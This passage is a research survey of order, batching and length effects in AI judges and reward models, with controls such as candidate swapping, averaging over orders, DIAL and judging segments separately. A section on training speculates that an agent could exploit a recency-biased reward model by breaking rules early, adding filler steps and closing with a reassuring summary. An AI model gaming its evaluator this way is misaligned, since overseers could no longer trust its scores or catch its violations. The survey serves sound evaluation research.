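An experiment with labels shows more clearly that the content of an earlier verdict matters. The researchers took 219 messages from a commercial compliance system that sorts messages into three categories, and for each one they showed GPT-4.1 one of the two wrong labels, chosen at random. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and its agreement with the displayed label rose from 11.4% to 18.7%. An attempt number doesn't indicate which wrong label to choose, so the label itself must have had an effect.

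The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on 222 messages that an earlier classifier had mislabelled. It corrected 21.6% of them when the prompt contained no information about the earlier attempt, 23.0% when the prompt mentioned only that this was a revision, and 11.3% when the prompt included the wrong label.

The researchers added information instead of rearranging it, so the influence of an earlier score on a later verdict is not strictly an order effect, though it resembles primacy.

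### Scoring different items in one session

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, studied reading reports from a graduate software-engineering course. Grok 4.1 Fast graded 50 reports either independently or in one continuous conversation, in alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order of file name. The researchers averaged three runs of each arrangement, then measured what share of the reports that human graders had given a B or lower fell in the bottom 20% of the model's ranking.

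That share was 5 of 12 reports (41.67%) for independent grading, 4 (33.33%) for the alphabetical sequence and 3 (25.00%) for the reverse sequence. When the researchers looked at the bottom 40% instead, independent grading and the reverse sequence tied at 50%. These results are weak evidence that independent grading is more accurate.

The grades from both sequences differed significantly from the independent grades, but not from each other (p = 0.151). Having a history seems to have affected the overall level of the grades more than its order did. Order may still have affected individual students' grades. The intraclass correlation between the two sequences was 0.53, where 1 means perfect agreement about the reports' relative standing. Repeated independent runs on all 180 reports from the course agreed better, at 0.67 or above.

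*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) directly tested whether recent items matter more than early ones. Twelve models gave yes-or-no verdicts on code, online comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts. Including earlier verdicts changed the most common verdict in 15.3% of cases, and five had about the same effect as 50. In a follow-up, Temkit placed five one-sided turns at the start of a 50-turn conversation, at the end or spread throughout, and found the same shift each time.

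This is evidence against recency in sessions. If earlier turns had kept 88% of their influence with each new turn, as in the bead simulation, the first of 50 turns would have had about 0.2% of the influence of the last.

The direction of the shift is less clear. Temkit describes a general pull towards "no", but by the paper's own formula, every kind of history made "yes" more likely. A separate test of GPT-4.1 Nano's probabilities is consistent with the formula's result.

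### Regrouping items in one prompt

Another way to save money is to put many items in one prompt and ask for all the verdicts at once. Xie and Alanwar (2026) did this in *Judged in Company* with batches of 25, using 2,000 items for each of three tasks. In their example, Qwen3-4B marked a student's correct answer as correct when grading it alone, only partly correct in two random batches, and correct in a third.

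| Task and models | Decisions that changed in a new random grouping |
|---|---|
| Harmful comments and short student answers, five models with 4–9 billion parameters | 11–22% |
| Harmful comments and short student answers, four models with 14–32 billion parameters | 6–15% |
| Star ratings of reviews, five models with 4–9 billion parameters | 2.9–3.9% |

On the first two tasks, relabeling the items or rewording the instructions changed at most 4–8% of the smaller models' decisions, so most of the changes seen after regrouping are due to the regrouping itself. Regrouping had little effect on star ratings, where the right decision is usually clear.

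Someone who checks only accuracy could easily miss the problem, because verdicts that become right can offset verdicts that become wrong. For the smaller models on comments and student answers, batching changed a standard measure of accuracy by between −0.033 and +0.010.

Small changes in a judge's underlying scores can also change many decisions. In Xie and Alanwar's statistical model, the share of decisions that flip grows roughly with the square root of the variance that the context adds. If the pass mark is at the median and the context accounts for 1% of the variance in scores, 4.5% of decisions flip. If the context accounts for 10%, the share rises to 14.4%.

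Moving an item to a new grouping changes which other items share its prompt, the order of those items, and the item's own position. The order of the other items accounted for 42–69% of the difference in underlying scores between groupings, and the item's position accounted for 9–32%. In a more precise follow-up, the set of items sharing the prompt accounted for 11–22%.

Reordering a batch cannot remove the effect of which items are in it. Xie and Alanwar had the smaller models judge each batch in nine orders and took a majority vote, which left 52–60% of the flips between groupings. Their model predicts that 42–45% would remain even if the set of items had no separate effect, because majority voting removes this kind of variation slowly.

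The judge's earlier verdicts and the other items' texts both affect its decisions. When the researchers replaced the earlier verdicts with those from another batch but kept the texts, 7–23% of decisions changed. When they replaced the texts and kept the verdicts, 9–26% changed. Reordering the other items changed 4.0% of decisions in the first slot, where the model writes its verdict before any other, and about 10–12% in the other slots they tested.

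Scoring several items in one prompt does not always make the verdicts worse. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (Korikov, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested how well three models score search results. In batches of 90, the models almost lost the ability to tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones towards the end of the list. They were much more consistent in batches of 30. With 15 repeated calls, scoring the passages in shuffled batches gave better relevance scores than scoring each passage alone.

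### Which results test the predicted recency

Few of these experiments rearrange evidence about a single claim, which is what a test of the prediction requires.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Bearing on the predicted recency |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Order of evidence about guilt | Direct test in the final round, with primacy as the reported result |
| *Elicitation Matters* | Order of observations | Shows that order matters, without a general direction |
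| Kumaran and colleagues | Direction of advice and visibility of the first answer | Tests the contrast effect, but not order |
| Samanta and colleagues | Amount of evidence and form of delivery | Measures the size of updates, but not order |
| Kapetanovic and colleagues | Presence of an old score | Shows only dependence on context |
| Temkit | Position and number of earlier verdicts on other items | Finds no recency between items, which the theory does not cover |
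| Zhou and colleagues | Presence and order of other reports | Shows only dependence on context |
| Xie and Alanwar | Order, slot and set of other items | Shows only dependence on context |

There is therefore no clear evidence so far that running scores produce recency in AI judges, and the one direct test suggests primacy instead. Gemma's behaviour suggests that the direction may be hard to predict because overreaction to opposing evidence should produce recency, while commitment to a visible first answer should produce primacy. An experimenter could separate the two effects by running the mirrored-order test once with the judge's earlier scores visible and once with them hidden. If other judges behave like Gemma, recency should be stronger when the scores are hidden.

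## Long transcripts and reward models

Most of the experiments so far used short prompts and judges that answer in words. But an agent's transcript can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and the training score may come from a reward model that reads the whole transcript and outputs one number.

### How a reward model produces its score

A reward model of the classic type reads the transcript once. Every token has its own vector, but the model computes the score from the last token's vector, h, because the causal mask lets only the last token draw on the whole text. A final layer converts h into the score:

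score = v · h + c,

where v is a learned list of weights, one for each number in h, and c is a constant. Whatever the model has extracted from step 3 or step 300 can affect the score only through h.

An AI judge that writes its reasons starts in the same way, but uses the last vector to choose a word. It adds that word to the text, then attends to the transcript again to choose the next one. By the time it gives a verdict, it may have returned to the transcript hundreds of times, and may have quoted an early step shortly before the verdict. In the EDB-Bio experiments, written reasoning shifted the order effect towards recency, although one would expect this process to give early evidence more weight.

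The two kinds of output also differ in precision. Igoe and colleagues found that models stating a probability in words used fewer than 100 distinct values across 13,056 answers per model, while their classifier's scores were 18 to 50 times finer. Rounding is therefore less likely to hide a small order effect in the classifier's scores.

That classifier, which had the largest order effect in EDB-Bio, is a close structural relative of a reward model, because its output layer also computes the score from the final token's vector. The likeness ends with the training. The classifier's loss for a true hypothesis was

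−ln p, where p = 1/(1 + e^−score).

A reward model trained on pairs usually has the loss

−ln(1/(1 + e^−(a − b))),

where a is the score of the better response and b the score of the worse one. Adding 1 to both scores leaves this loss unchanged. Suppose two responses follow the same long conversation, and rearranging that conversation raises both scores equally. Pairwise training would do nothing to correct the shift, whereas the classifier's training penalises any score that is too high or too low. A reward model's raw scores might therefore depend on order even more than the classifier's do.

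The classifier was also given experimental results rather than a record of an agent's conduct, and its skill transferred poorly. When Igoe and colleagues trained it on two areas of biology and tested it on the third, it kept 26% to 70% of its performance, depending on the area. Its order effect is therefore a reason to test for order effects in chat and agent reward models, but not a good estimate of what those tests would find.

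### A position test of a reward signal

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, tested whether a reward depended on the position of evidence in a long document. They trained Qwen3 models to answer questions about long documents, and rewarded them for quoting useful passages as well as for answering correctly. A separate copy of Qwen3-4B, whose weights stayed fixed, supplied the reward for each quotation:

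reward = 1 − L(passage | question, document) / L(passage).

L is the average negative log-probability of the passage's tokens, so it is higher when the model gives them lower probability. If L is 5 for the passage on its own and 0.5 given the question and document, the reward is 0.9.

The researchers suspected that the fixed model might find text near the end of a document easier to predict, which would give late passages higher rewards. They moved the evidence to points about 5%, 50% and 95% of the way through the document, keeping the question, evidence and background text the same. The mean rewards were 0.86, 0.86 and 0.85. In a related test, a document contained two random identification codes, and the question asked for one of them. The requested code always earned the higher reward, even after the researchers swapped their positions.

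This null result applies only to that setting. The reward measures how predictable a passage becomes once the model can see it, which is close to measuring whether the model can copy it. A model could copy a sentence equally well from anywhere in a document and still give early and late evidence different weights in a verdict. The test also had no conflicting evidence. Yu and colleagues report the three means without a sample size or spread, so it is unclear how large a difference the test could have missed.

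Direct tests of order effects in reward models are hard to find. EDB-Bio and LongR provide the clearest, but neither used a model trained on human preferences or moved steps within an agent's transcript. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) defines nine ways to alter an agent's transcript, such as removing a step or swapping a tool, but reports results only for ordinary text. It also changes the order of two candidates rather than the order of evidence within one.

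### Accuracy on longer inputs

Researchers have measured the effect of length much more often. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,171 pairs of agent transcripts, one better and one worse in each pair. Reward models scored the two transcripts separately. AI judges compared them in a single prompt, once in each order, and the researchers averaged the results. The best judge, Qwen-Plus, was right 70.0% of the time and the best reward model 69.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

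Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens. It fell sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than chance. The accuracy of pairwise judges fell fastest, while that of reward models declined more gradually. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judges lost accuracy because their prompts contained two full transcripts. The longest single transcript has about 30,000 tokens, so the inputs above 32,000 are probably joined pairs. Even the category with the longest transcripts averages about 6,500 tokens per transcript, so these inputs must also be rare, and accuracy measured on so few pairs is imprecise.

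Measuring length in turns instead of tokens gives a different picture.

| Turns in the transcript | AI judges' accuracy | Reward models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

On the transcripts with the most turns, the reward models scored close to chance, while the judges did better than they did on the shortest transcripts. The type of task partly explains this uneven pattern, because short and long transcripts tend to come from different tasks. Tasks where the agent's tools are irrelevant or unavailable average 2.2 turns, and tasks about recovering from errors average 15.4.

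In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem, where an evaluator must check answers against a long text. Their benchmark, Long-RewardBench, has contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. In a preliminary test, they gave four models that write their judgments 150 pairs of answers in each of seven length ranges. With contexts under 1,000 tokens, most of the models did well, and one was right almost every time on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, the accuracy of all four fell below 50%, and none recovered consistently at greater lengths.

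Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on reasoning tasks at 128,000 tokens. Guessing between two answers would score about 50%, so the model was not guessing. Tang and colleagues found that the models often ignored the required output format on long inputs, which may explain the score.

To fix this, they train the model in two stages. In the first, they find the passages that matter for a judgment and have a strong model judge the answers from those passages alone. They then pad the passages with the text they had left out until the context is long, keep the strong model's judgment as the label, and train on these long examples along with ordinary short ones. In the second stage, several models score each answer separately and explain their scores. Training then favours explanations that match the majority's judgment over those that contradict it.

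The method raised Qwen3-8B's average on the benchmark from 31.3% to 43.9%, above the 40.9% of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 6.4 points above the 37.5% that Tang and colleagues give for random choice. They also tried two standard ways of extending the length a model can handle, which improved accuracy somewhat on long inputs but made the model clearly worse on short ones.

In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of three AI judges assessing web agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successful runs in the shortest third of transcripts, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. For GPT-4o, the figures were 88% and 36%. If two agents each succeeded on half their tasks and GPT-4o never passed a failure, the measured success rate at those rates would be 44% for an agent with short transcripts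 and 18% for one with long transcripts. Ameur and colleagues caution that the figures do not show that length alone caused the drop, because long runs may differ in other ways.

### Separating length from order

None of these declines shows an order effect, because nobody rearranged the evidence. A judge could become less accurate on long transcripts because it overlooks steps at random or because it overlooks mainly the early ones. Accuracy could fall in the same way in both cases, but only in the second would the judgment depend on the order of the steps.

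An experimenter can separate order effects from length effects by putting the same decisive step at the start, middle and end of transcripts of several lengths. Comparing positions at a fixed length measures the order effect, and comparing lengths after averaging over positions measures the length effect. The table gives invented results for two judges that are both right 90% of the time on 4,000-token transcripts, wherever the step is.

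| Accuracy at 64,000 tokens | Step at the start | Step in the middle | Step at the end | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 66% | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Judge B | 50% | 58% | 90% | 66% |

Both judges lose 24 points of accuracy on average. Judge A's loss depends only on the transcript's length, while judge B loses accuracy only when the step comes before the end.

### When evidence of failure appears

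The average in that table weights every position equally, but decisive steps are not spread evenly in real transcripts. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three AI judges read complete records of failed conversations and agent runs and rate every turn from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the failure. The table counts turns with an average rating of 4 or more.

| Data | Share of turns rated highly relevant | Average position of the first one |
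|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 4.7% | 73% of the way through |
| Appointment booking | 5.4% | 84% |
| Persuasion to donate to charity | 9.0% | 59% |
| Agents using apps (AppWorld) | 11.3% | 63% |
| Agents in a text-based household (ALFWorld) | 9.5% | 69% |

Signs of failure were thus sparse and tended to come late. On data like this, a judge that gives too much weight to endings can look accurate. Suppose the decisive step is in the first third of a transcript 10% of the time, the middle third 20% and the last third 70%. Given the earlier table's figures for the start, middle and end, judge A would still be right 66% of the time, but judge B would be right 80% of the time. A developer who chose between them on ordinary transcripts would pick judge B, which has the order effect.

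Using AI judges to establish this pattern is somewhat circular, because judges that favour late text might also rate late turns as more relevant. Human annotators checked 50 of the records and found the same sparse, late pattern, which makes it less likely that judge bias explains the result. Their ratings correlated with the judges' average at 0.49 to 0.74, depending on the dataset. Baidya and colleagues treat the ratings as descriptive, since the turn that reveals a failure is not necessarily the one that caused it. For example, an agent may make the fatal mistake at step 5 and see the first error message at step 60.

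### A small discount over many steps

A slight preference for recent evidence can become a large one in a long transcript. As a hypothetical illustration, take a judge that follows the weighted Bayesian model and keeps 97% of its previous log-odds at each step. By the end of a 100-step transcript, the remaining weights are

step 5: 0.97^95 = 0.055, or about 5.5%,

step 95: 0.97^5 = 0.859, or about 86%.

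Suppose a safety violation should lower the log-odds of acceptable conduct by 4, and the rest of the transcript raises them by 2. If the violation gets its full weight, the probability of acceptable conduct is 12%. The judge would give 19% if the violation came at step 95, and 86% if it came at step 5.

A short test could easily miss this problem. With ten items and the same discount, the first item keeps 76% of its weight. Even if a judge kept 98% of the weight at each step, evidence from step 5 of 100 would end up with only 15% of its original weight. No experiment has shown that any judge or reward model discounts at a constant rate over so many steps. A transformer does not have to work this way, because it can attend directly to step 5 when it reaches the end.

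Baidya and colleagues designed their own failure monitor so that routine turns do not displace earlier signs of failure. It estimates how much each turn contributes to the risk of failure and keeps the largest contributions so far. They combined these with a simpler predictor trained to forecast the final outcome from each partial transcript. This raised the best accuracy on the customer-support data from 69.5% to 81.3% and also improved accuracy on the other four datasets. The gain may have come from identifying the important turns rather than from retaining them longer.

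Some evaluators seem to make the opposite error. Wang and colleagues found that judges often failed to penalise a safety violation at the end of a transcript if many harmless turns came before it. Judges also rewarded agents for completing the user's original request after the user had changed it. Both errors resemble primacy effects, but Wang and colleagues identified them by analysing judges' mistakes and did not test whether moving the violation changed the judgement. In the second case, the order of the instructions matters because the new one replaces the old one.

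### Judging by the outcome

Reading only the end of a transcript is an extreme way to overweight it. Mohammadi (2026) studied this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated customer-support desk. A script produced correct runs, and Mohammadi inserted one fault at a time, such as issuing a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible. Four of the six types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged.

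A judge with 14 billion parameters that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these hidden faults, depending on the type. It had not detected anything, though. Each faulty run had the same request and reply as the correct run it came from, so the judge flagged both or neither. Mohammadi therefore measures

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged,

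which was zero for all four types. The same model flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of 100 correct runs when it saw every step and had instructions to check each one.

A judge that sees the whole transcript may not use all of it. In a later experiment, the model saw every step but was told to judge only whether the reply was at fault. Its paired discrimination on the hidden faults was 0.69, compared with 1.00 when it had to check each step. Without that requirement, it still caught every unauthorised or incorrect refund, but it missed most cases in which the agent had looked up the wrong information.

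Checking each step had its own weakness, as the judge often missed errors at the end. In 50 runs, the researcher added one of four invented promises to an otherwise correct reply. The step-checking judge flagged all eight runs that promised an apology voucher, but only one of the 42 runs with the other three promises.

Mohammadi also had a model run the support desk itself 60 times, and an automatic checker found faults in 13 of the runs. In all 13, the agent had stopped too early, which usually affects the reply. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of these runs and the step-checking judge flagged six. The reply-only judge therefore looks better on detected failures alone, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that passed the checker, compared with four for the step-checking judge. The runs were short and the judges were small, so the study does not measure how judges handle long transcripts.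 It does show that the mix of faults in a test can favour a judge that ignores most of the record.

### What training on such scores would reward

None of these experiments trained an agent on scores with a known order effect, so the consequences for training have to be inferred. Training makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the reward model discounted earlier evidence by 3% a step, a violation at step 5 of 100 would lower the score about a fifteenth as much as the same violation at step 95. Each harmless step after a violation would shrink the penalty further, and 23 of them would halve it. The agent could learn to break rules early, add unnecessary steps and finish with a reassuring summary. A reward model that overweighted early evidence would instead encourage the agent to be careful early on and would penalize later violations less.

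Agents can find weaknesses of this kind on their own. Yu and colleagues tried a version of their reward that measured the absolute drop in surprise instead of the relative drop. They report that the model then tended to quote wordy or obscure passages, because surprise can fall further on text that is hard to predict. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 32.4% on a test of long-document reasoning with this reward and 36.2% with the relative one.

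An evaluator's errors also matter when a developer uses the evaluator only to choose among finished attempts. Wang and colleagues generated four attempts at each task in a tool-use benchmark and had different evaluators pick one. Always taking the first attempt scored 48.7%, and always picking the best one would have scored 61.5%. Picking with Qwen-Plus scored 55.1%, while picking with a judge that had been close to chance on the transcript benchmark scored 49.4%.

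Some order effects would do little harm in training. Many methods score several attempts at the same task and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If a search tool's arbitrary ordering of documents raised every attempt's score by 0.1, the same attempts would still be reinforced. But the order of an agent's own steps varies between attempts and is partly under the agent's control. An order effect there can change which attempts are reinforced, and the agent can learn to exploit it.

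## Controls and what they cost

Most controls for order effects need extra model calls. Some present the material in several orders and combine the verdicts, while others keep the material that causes the effect out of the prompt. Training the judge to resist order effects takes extra computation before the judge is used. No control removes every kind of order effect, and at least one popular design makes verdicts worse.

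### Swapping the candidates

The standard control for pairwise judging is to run every comparison in both orders. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to accept the verdict if the same answer wins both times and to record a tie otherwise. This takes two calls per pair and prevents a preference for the first or second position from determining the winner. It doesn't correct for other biases, such as a preference for longer answers, or for the effects of the order of material within each answer.

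The standard advice, to record a tie when swapping two answers changes the verdict, can leave few winners. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of answers in 1,120 pairs, and the two verdicts conflicted on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 76% for Llama 3 8B. With Llama as the judge, this rule would leave a winner on at most 24% of the pairs.

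Zarei and colleagues reduced the conflicts by having judges analyse the summaries in writing on each criterion before comparing them, and by allowing a verdict of "equal". Together, these changes cut total disagreement between orders by 44–65% compared with criterion-by-criterion judging without either. But the same summary won in both orders in only 9–29% of comparisons, and the verdict was "equal" in both orders in 51–67%. Part of the improvement therefore comes from ties. The researchers did not test whether the remaining verdicts matched human judgements more closely.

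### Three ways to combine verdicts

A developer who has verdicts from several orders can combine them by averaging the log-odds, averaging the probabilities or taking a majority vote. Suppose a judge reads the same evidence in three orders and gives probabilities of 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45 that a piece of work is acceptable.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average the log-odds | (2.94 − 0.20 − 0.20) / 3 = 0.85 | 0.70, accept |
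| Average the probabilities | (0.95 + 0.45 + 0.45) / 3 | 0.62, accept |
| Majority vote at 0.5 | One accepts, two reject | Reject |

Averaging log-odds is right if each order adds a fixed amount to the judge's log-odds and those amounts cancel out, as in the σ(Δ + b) model of slot preference. However, one extreme answer can dominate the result. If the first probability were 0.9999 instead of 0.95, the combined result would rise from 0.70 to 0.95, while the average probability would barely change. A stated probability of 100% has infinite log-odds, so the developer would have to cap it first.

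Averaging probabilities across orders is safer in that respect. Chlon and colleagues also note that the log loss (a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities) of the averaged prediction can never exceed the average log loss of the predictions from the separate orders.

Averaging a judge's probabilities over both presentation orders can distort a ranking, as Cai and colleagues explain. Suppose A is better than B by 1 unit of log-odds and B is better than C by 1, so A is better than C by 2. If the judge's slot preference is b = 2, the averaged probabilities are 0.61 for A over B, 0.61 for B over C and 0.74 for A over C. In log-odds, these are 0.45, 0.45 and 1.05. The first two add up to 0.90 instead of 1.05, so no single set of quality scores fits all three comparisons.

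A majority vote works with any judge, even one that gives only a verdict, but it doesn't account for how close each verdict was. In the three-order example, 0.45 counts the same as a firm rejection.

### Reordering rubrics and evidence

A list of five scores has 120 possible orders. Xu and colleagues used a balanced set of ten, made up of the five rotations of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (such as 2, 3, 4, 5, 1) and the five rotations of the reversed list.

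This balance mattered little. Scores from ten random orders correlated with human ratings about as well as scores from the ten balanced orders in 10 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. Fewer than ten orders also gave most of the benefit.

| Judgments per item | Share of the ten-order gain in correlation with people |
|---|---|
| One fixed order, ten times | 8% |
| Three balanced orders | 70% |
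| Five balanced orders | 87% |
| Ten balanced orders | 100% |

Three to five random orders are therefore a reasonable choice, though they require three to five judgments instead of one. The balanced set clearly improved the correlation in 8 of the 12 combinations, by at most 0.083, compared with ten readings in the usual order. Most of these improvements were for judges with a strong position bias. Changing the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, had almost no effect on the bias.

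Averaging also works for sets of evidence whose order is arbitrary, such as retrieved passages, though it mainly improves the probabilities rather than the final choice. In Chlon and colleagues' test on 1,200 exam questions, averaging over 16 orders of the worked examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 69.9% to 70.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The averaged prediction was wrong on 359 questions. On 319 of those, the model was wrong in every order, so no method of combining the orders could have corrected it.

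### Why averaging leaves the batch effect

When one prompt contains many items, reordering them does not change which items the judge sees together. If 24 weak essays make the 25th look good, they may do so in every order. Xie and Alanwar express this as

remaining variance = V_items + V_order / m,

where m is the number of orders, V_items is the variance due to which items share the prompt, and V_order is the variance due to their arrangement. More orders shrink only the second term.

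In their voting experiment, V_items was about 17% of the total variance, so averaging scores over nine orders should leave 0.17 + 0.83/9 = 0.26 of the original variance. Flips grow roughly with the square root of the variance, so about 51% of them should remain. The researchers measured 49–60%. Majority votes left 71–76% of the flips after three orders, 60–69% after five, and more than half after nine.

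Voting over different random batches averages out the influence of particular neighbours, but not the effect of batching itself. Verdicts from a single batch differed from one-item-per-prompt grading on 10.9–19.8% of decisions, and a majority vote over 15 batches still differed on 8.4–17.8%. But where the two methods differed, the 15-batch majority matched the human label more often than single-item grading did in 4 of the 10 combinations of model and task.

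### DIAL and limited human labels

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* also suggests using several judges with different candidate orders. The judges' slot preferences cancel out only if they are about equally strong, and in earlier measurements they ranged from almost zero to 4.7 units of log-odds. DIAL, developed by Cai and colleagues, instead estimates each judge's preference and removes it, in four steps.

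1. For each judge, DIAL fits the σ(Δ + b) model, with a quality score for every candidate and one slot preference, b.
2. It finds the pattern of scores that the judges have in common, after removing their slot preferences.
3. It rescales this common pattern to fit a small set of human comparisons.
4. It chooses how much to rely on the judges by estimating how well each choice would predict a human comparison left out of the data.

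The third step saves human labels because it estimates far fewer numbers. Ranking 20 models from human comparisons alone means estimating 19 independent scores, while rescaling the common pattern means estimating one. For a large number n of human comparisons, the expected excess prediction loss is approximately

human labels alone: 19 / (2n),

rescaled judge scores: 1 / (2n) + misfit,

where the misfit measures how far human preferences depart from the judges' common pattern. With 400 comparisons, the two losses are 0.024 and 0.001 plus the misfit. The judges help as long as the misfit is below 0.0225. With 3,200 comparisons, that limit falls to 0.0028, so a biased panel of judges becomes a liability as human data accumulate. This is why DIAL adjusts the weight.

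Cai and colleagues tested DIAL on more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges. When only 5% of the comparisons appeared in the reverse order, DIAL's predictions of human choices stayed stable, while those of a method that ignored order became much worse. In principle, DIAL can therefore remove a slot preference with little more than one call per pair instead of two.

On Chatbot Arena, DIAL ranked models well with few human labels. Ranking from human comparisons alone sometimes had no finite solution with fewer than 800 comparisons. An existing method, given the same order-corrected judge scores, did almost as well as DIAL where it could be run, and slightly better with 3,200 human labels. Much of the benefit may therefore come from correcting for order and using any human labels at all, more than from how DIAL combines those labels with the judge scores.

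DIAL assumes that a judge's slot preference is the same for every pair. This may not hold, because in earlier results, moving the article from before the summaries to after them reversed some judges' slot preferences. A developer should therefore estimate b with the same prompt and the same kind of material the judge will assess. The method also needs many comparisons among the same candidates, so it suits a leaderboard better than a verdict on one transcript.

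Human labels can also correct errors that reordering does not affect. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges graded 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average, although their correlations with human scores were similar (0.47 to 0.56). Shifting each judge's scores to match 10 human-graded essays reduced the typical error from 191 to 167 points, and using 100 essays reduced it to 160. Repeating the same call made the scores more stable but not more accurate.

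In Sunkavalli's study, moving to a newer version of a judge shifted its average score by up to 133 points. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays reliably detected four of the five version changes. A correction for order effects could also stop working when the judge changes, so it would be sensible to rerun a small swap test after each change.

### Isolating items and hiding scores

Giving each item its own prompt removes all influence from the other items, but the judge must then read the instructions again for every item. Xie and Alanwar cite a 2026 study by Pipal and colleagues in which batches of 25 to 100 items cut token costs by more than 80% and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points.

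Caching, which lets a provider reuse its processing of text that many prompts share, recovers most of the cost. If the instructions have S tokens, each item has L tokens, a batch has k items, and cached text costs a fraction c of the normal price, the input cost per item is

one item per prompt, cached: cS + L,

batch, uncached: S/k + L,

batch, cached: cS/k + L.

Suppose the instructions take 2,000 tokens, each item takes 200, a batch holds 25 items, and cached tokens are billed at a tenth of the full price (c = 0.1). Judging each item in isolation then costs the equivalent of 400 full-price tokens per item with caching and 2,200 without it. Batching costs 280 per item without caching and 208 with it. Caching requires the shared text to come before the item, and some providers cache only prefixes above a minimum length.

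Smaller batches are a poor compromise. Even with five items per prompt, 9–16% of decisions differed from single-item grading, compared with 12–23% for batches of 50. Xie and Alanwar suggest grading ambiguous items one at a time and say batching may be acceptable for easy ones, such as star ratings, if the developer measures its effect.

Sunkavalli compared scoring all five essay criteria in one call with scoring each in a separate call. Separate calls roughly halved the halo effect, in which a general impression of an essay influences all its scores. They also prevent the order of the criteria from affecting the scores, but they require five calls instead of one.

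A developer can have the judge score a revised piece of work in a fresh session that omits the old score, so the judge can't anchor on it. This requires no extra calls, but it discards any useful information the old score contained, which is acceptable if the aim is an independent second opinion.

Isolating a running score costs more, because each fresh call has to include all the evidence so far. For a transcript of 100 steps with 300 tokens each, the judge would read about 1.5 million tokens instead of 30,000. If cached tokens are billed at a tenth of the normal price, the cost falls to that of 178,500 full-price tokens, about six times the cost of reading the transcript once. Hiding earlier scores may also leave a different problem, since Gemma 3 12B changed its mind more readily when its first answer was hidden, and it overreacted to opposing advice.

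### Judging segments separately

A developer can also divide a record into segments, judge each in a separate call and combine the results by arithmetic. Each call estimates the likelihood ratio of one segment. The final log-odds are

prior log-odds + λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ,

where each λ is the logarithm of one segment's ratio. The sum is the same in any order, and no call sees another segment, so the order of the segments cannot affect the result.

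Suppose the claim is that an agent's software update is safe to release, and the judge starts from even odds.

| Segment | Likelihood ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The test suite passes | 4 | 1.386 |
| A security scan finds a problem | 1/5 | −1.609 |
| The agent's closing summary reports success | 3 | 1.099 |
| Total | 2.4 | 0.876 |

The final probability is 2.4 / 3.4 = 0.71. But if the closing summary reports success only because the tests passed, it adds no evidence for a reader who has already seen the test results, so its ratio should be 1. The final odds are then 0.8 and the probability is 0.44. Counting the test result twice moves the probability across 0.5, making acceptance more likely than rejection.

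The correct sum uses the ratio of each segment given the segments before it. But the judge has to read the earlier segments to estimate those ratios, so an order effect is possible again. One compromise is to put closely related segments in the same call and add the results only across groups.

Separate calls can also miss evidence that appears only when segments are read together. An agent might copy a password in one segment and upload a file in another. A judge that sees each segment alone could find both steps harmless and miss the leak.

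The starting probability, or prior, can also be counted more than once. Suppose the prompt says that three-quarters of similar updates are safe, and the judge gives probabilities of 92%, 38% and 90% for the three segments. Each answer includes the prior odds of 3, so multiplying the three odds counts the prior three times and gives 64.8, or 98%. If the segments are independent, dividing by 3 twice gives the correct odds of 7.2, or 88%.

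This method needs one call per segment but reads each part of the record only once, apart from the repeated instructions. Adding ratios this way is sound probability theory, but its value for AI judges depends on whether their separate estimates are accurate. The EDB-Bio experiments give a mixed indication, since separate effects added up well for GPT-5.6-sol but badly for Qwen3 without written reasoning.

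### Deciding from extracted notes

Some developers have a judge extract the relevant evidence and then decide from those notes alone. This could protect the verdict from the layout of the original text. Singh (2026) tested it in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* with 1,500 pairs of answers, two judges, both candidate orders and four procedures, a total of 24,000 judgments.

In standard judging, the model read both answers, explained its reasoning and chose a winner or a tie. Structured judging also required it to list criteria and exact evidence before the verdict, in the same call. With the "evidence lock", the model wrote notes on both answers in one call, without choosing a winner, then judged from those notes alone in a second call. In the pointwise version, it wrote notes on each answer in a separate call, then compared the notes in a third.

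| Procedure | Calls | Output tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agreement with people, Claude / GPT-5 | Verdict changed after swap, Claude / GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 1,279 | 75% / 76% | 11% / 8% |
| Structured | 1 | 1,864 | 76% / 76% | 9% / 8% |
| Evidence lock | 2 | 4,183 | 72% / 70% | 19% / 16% |
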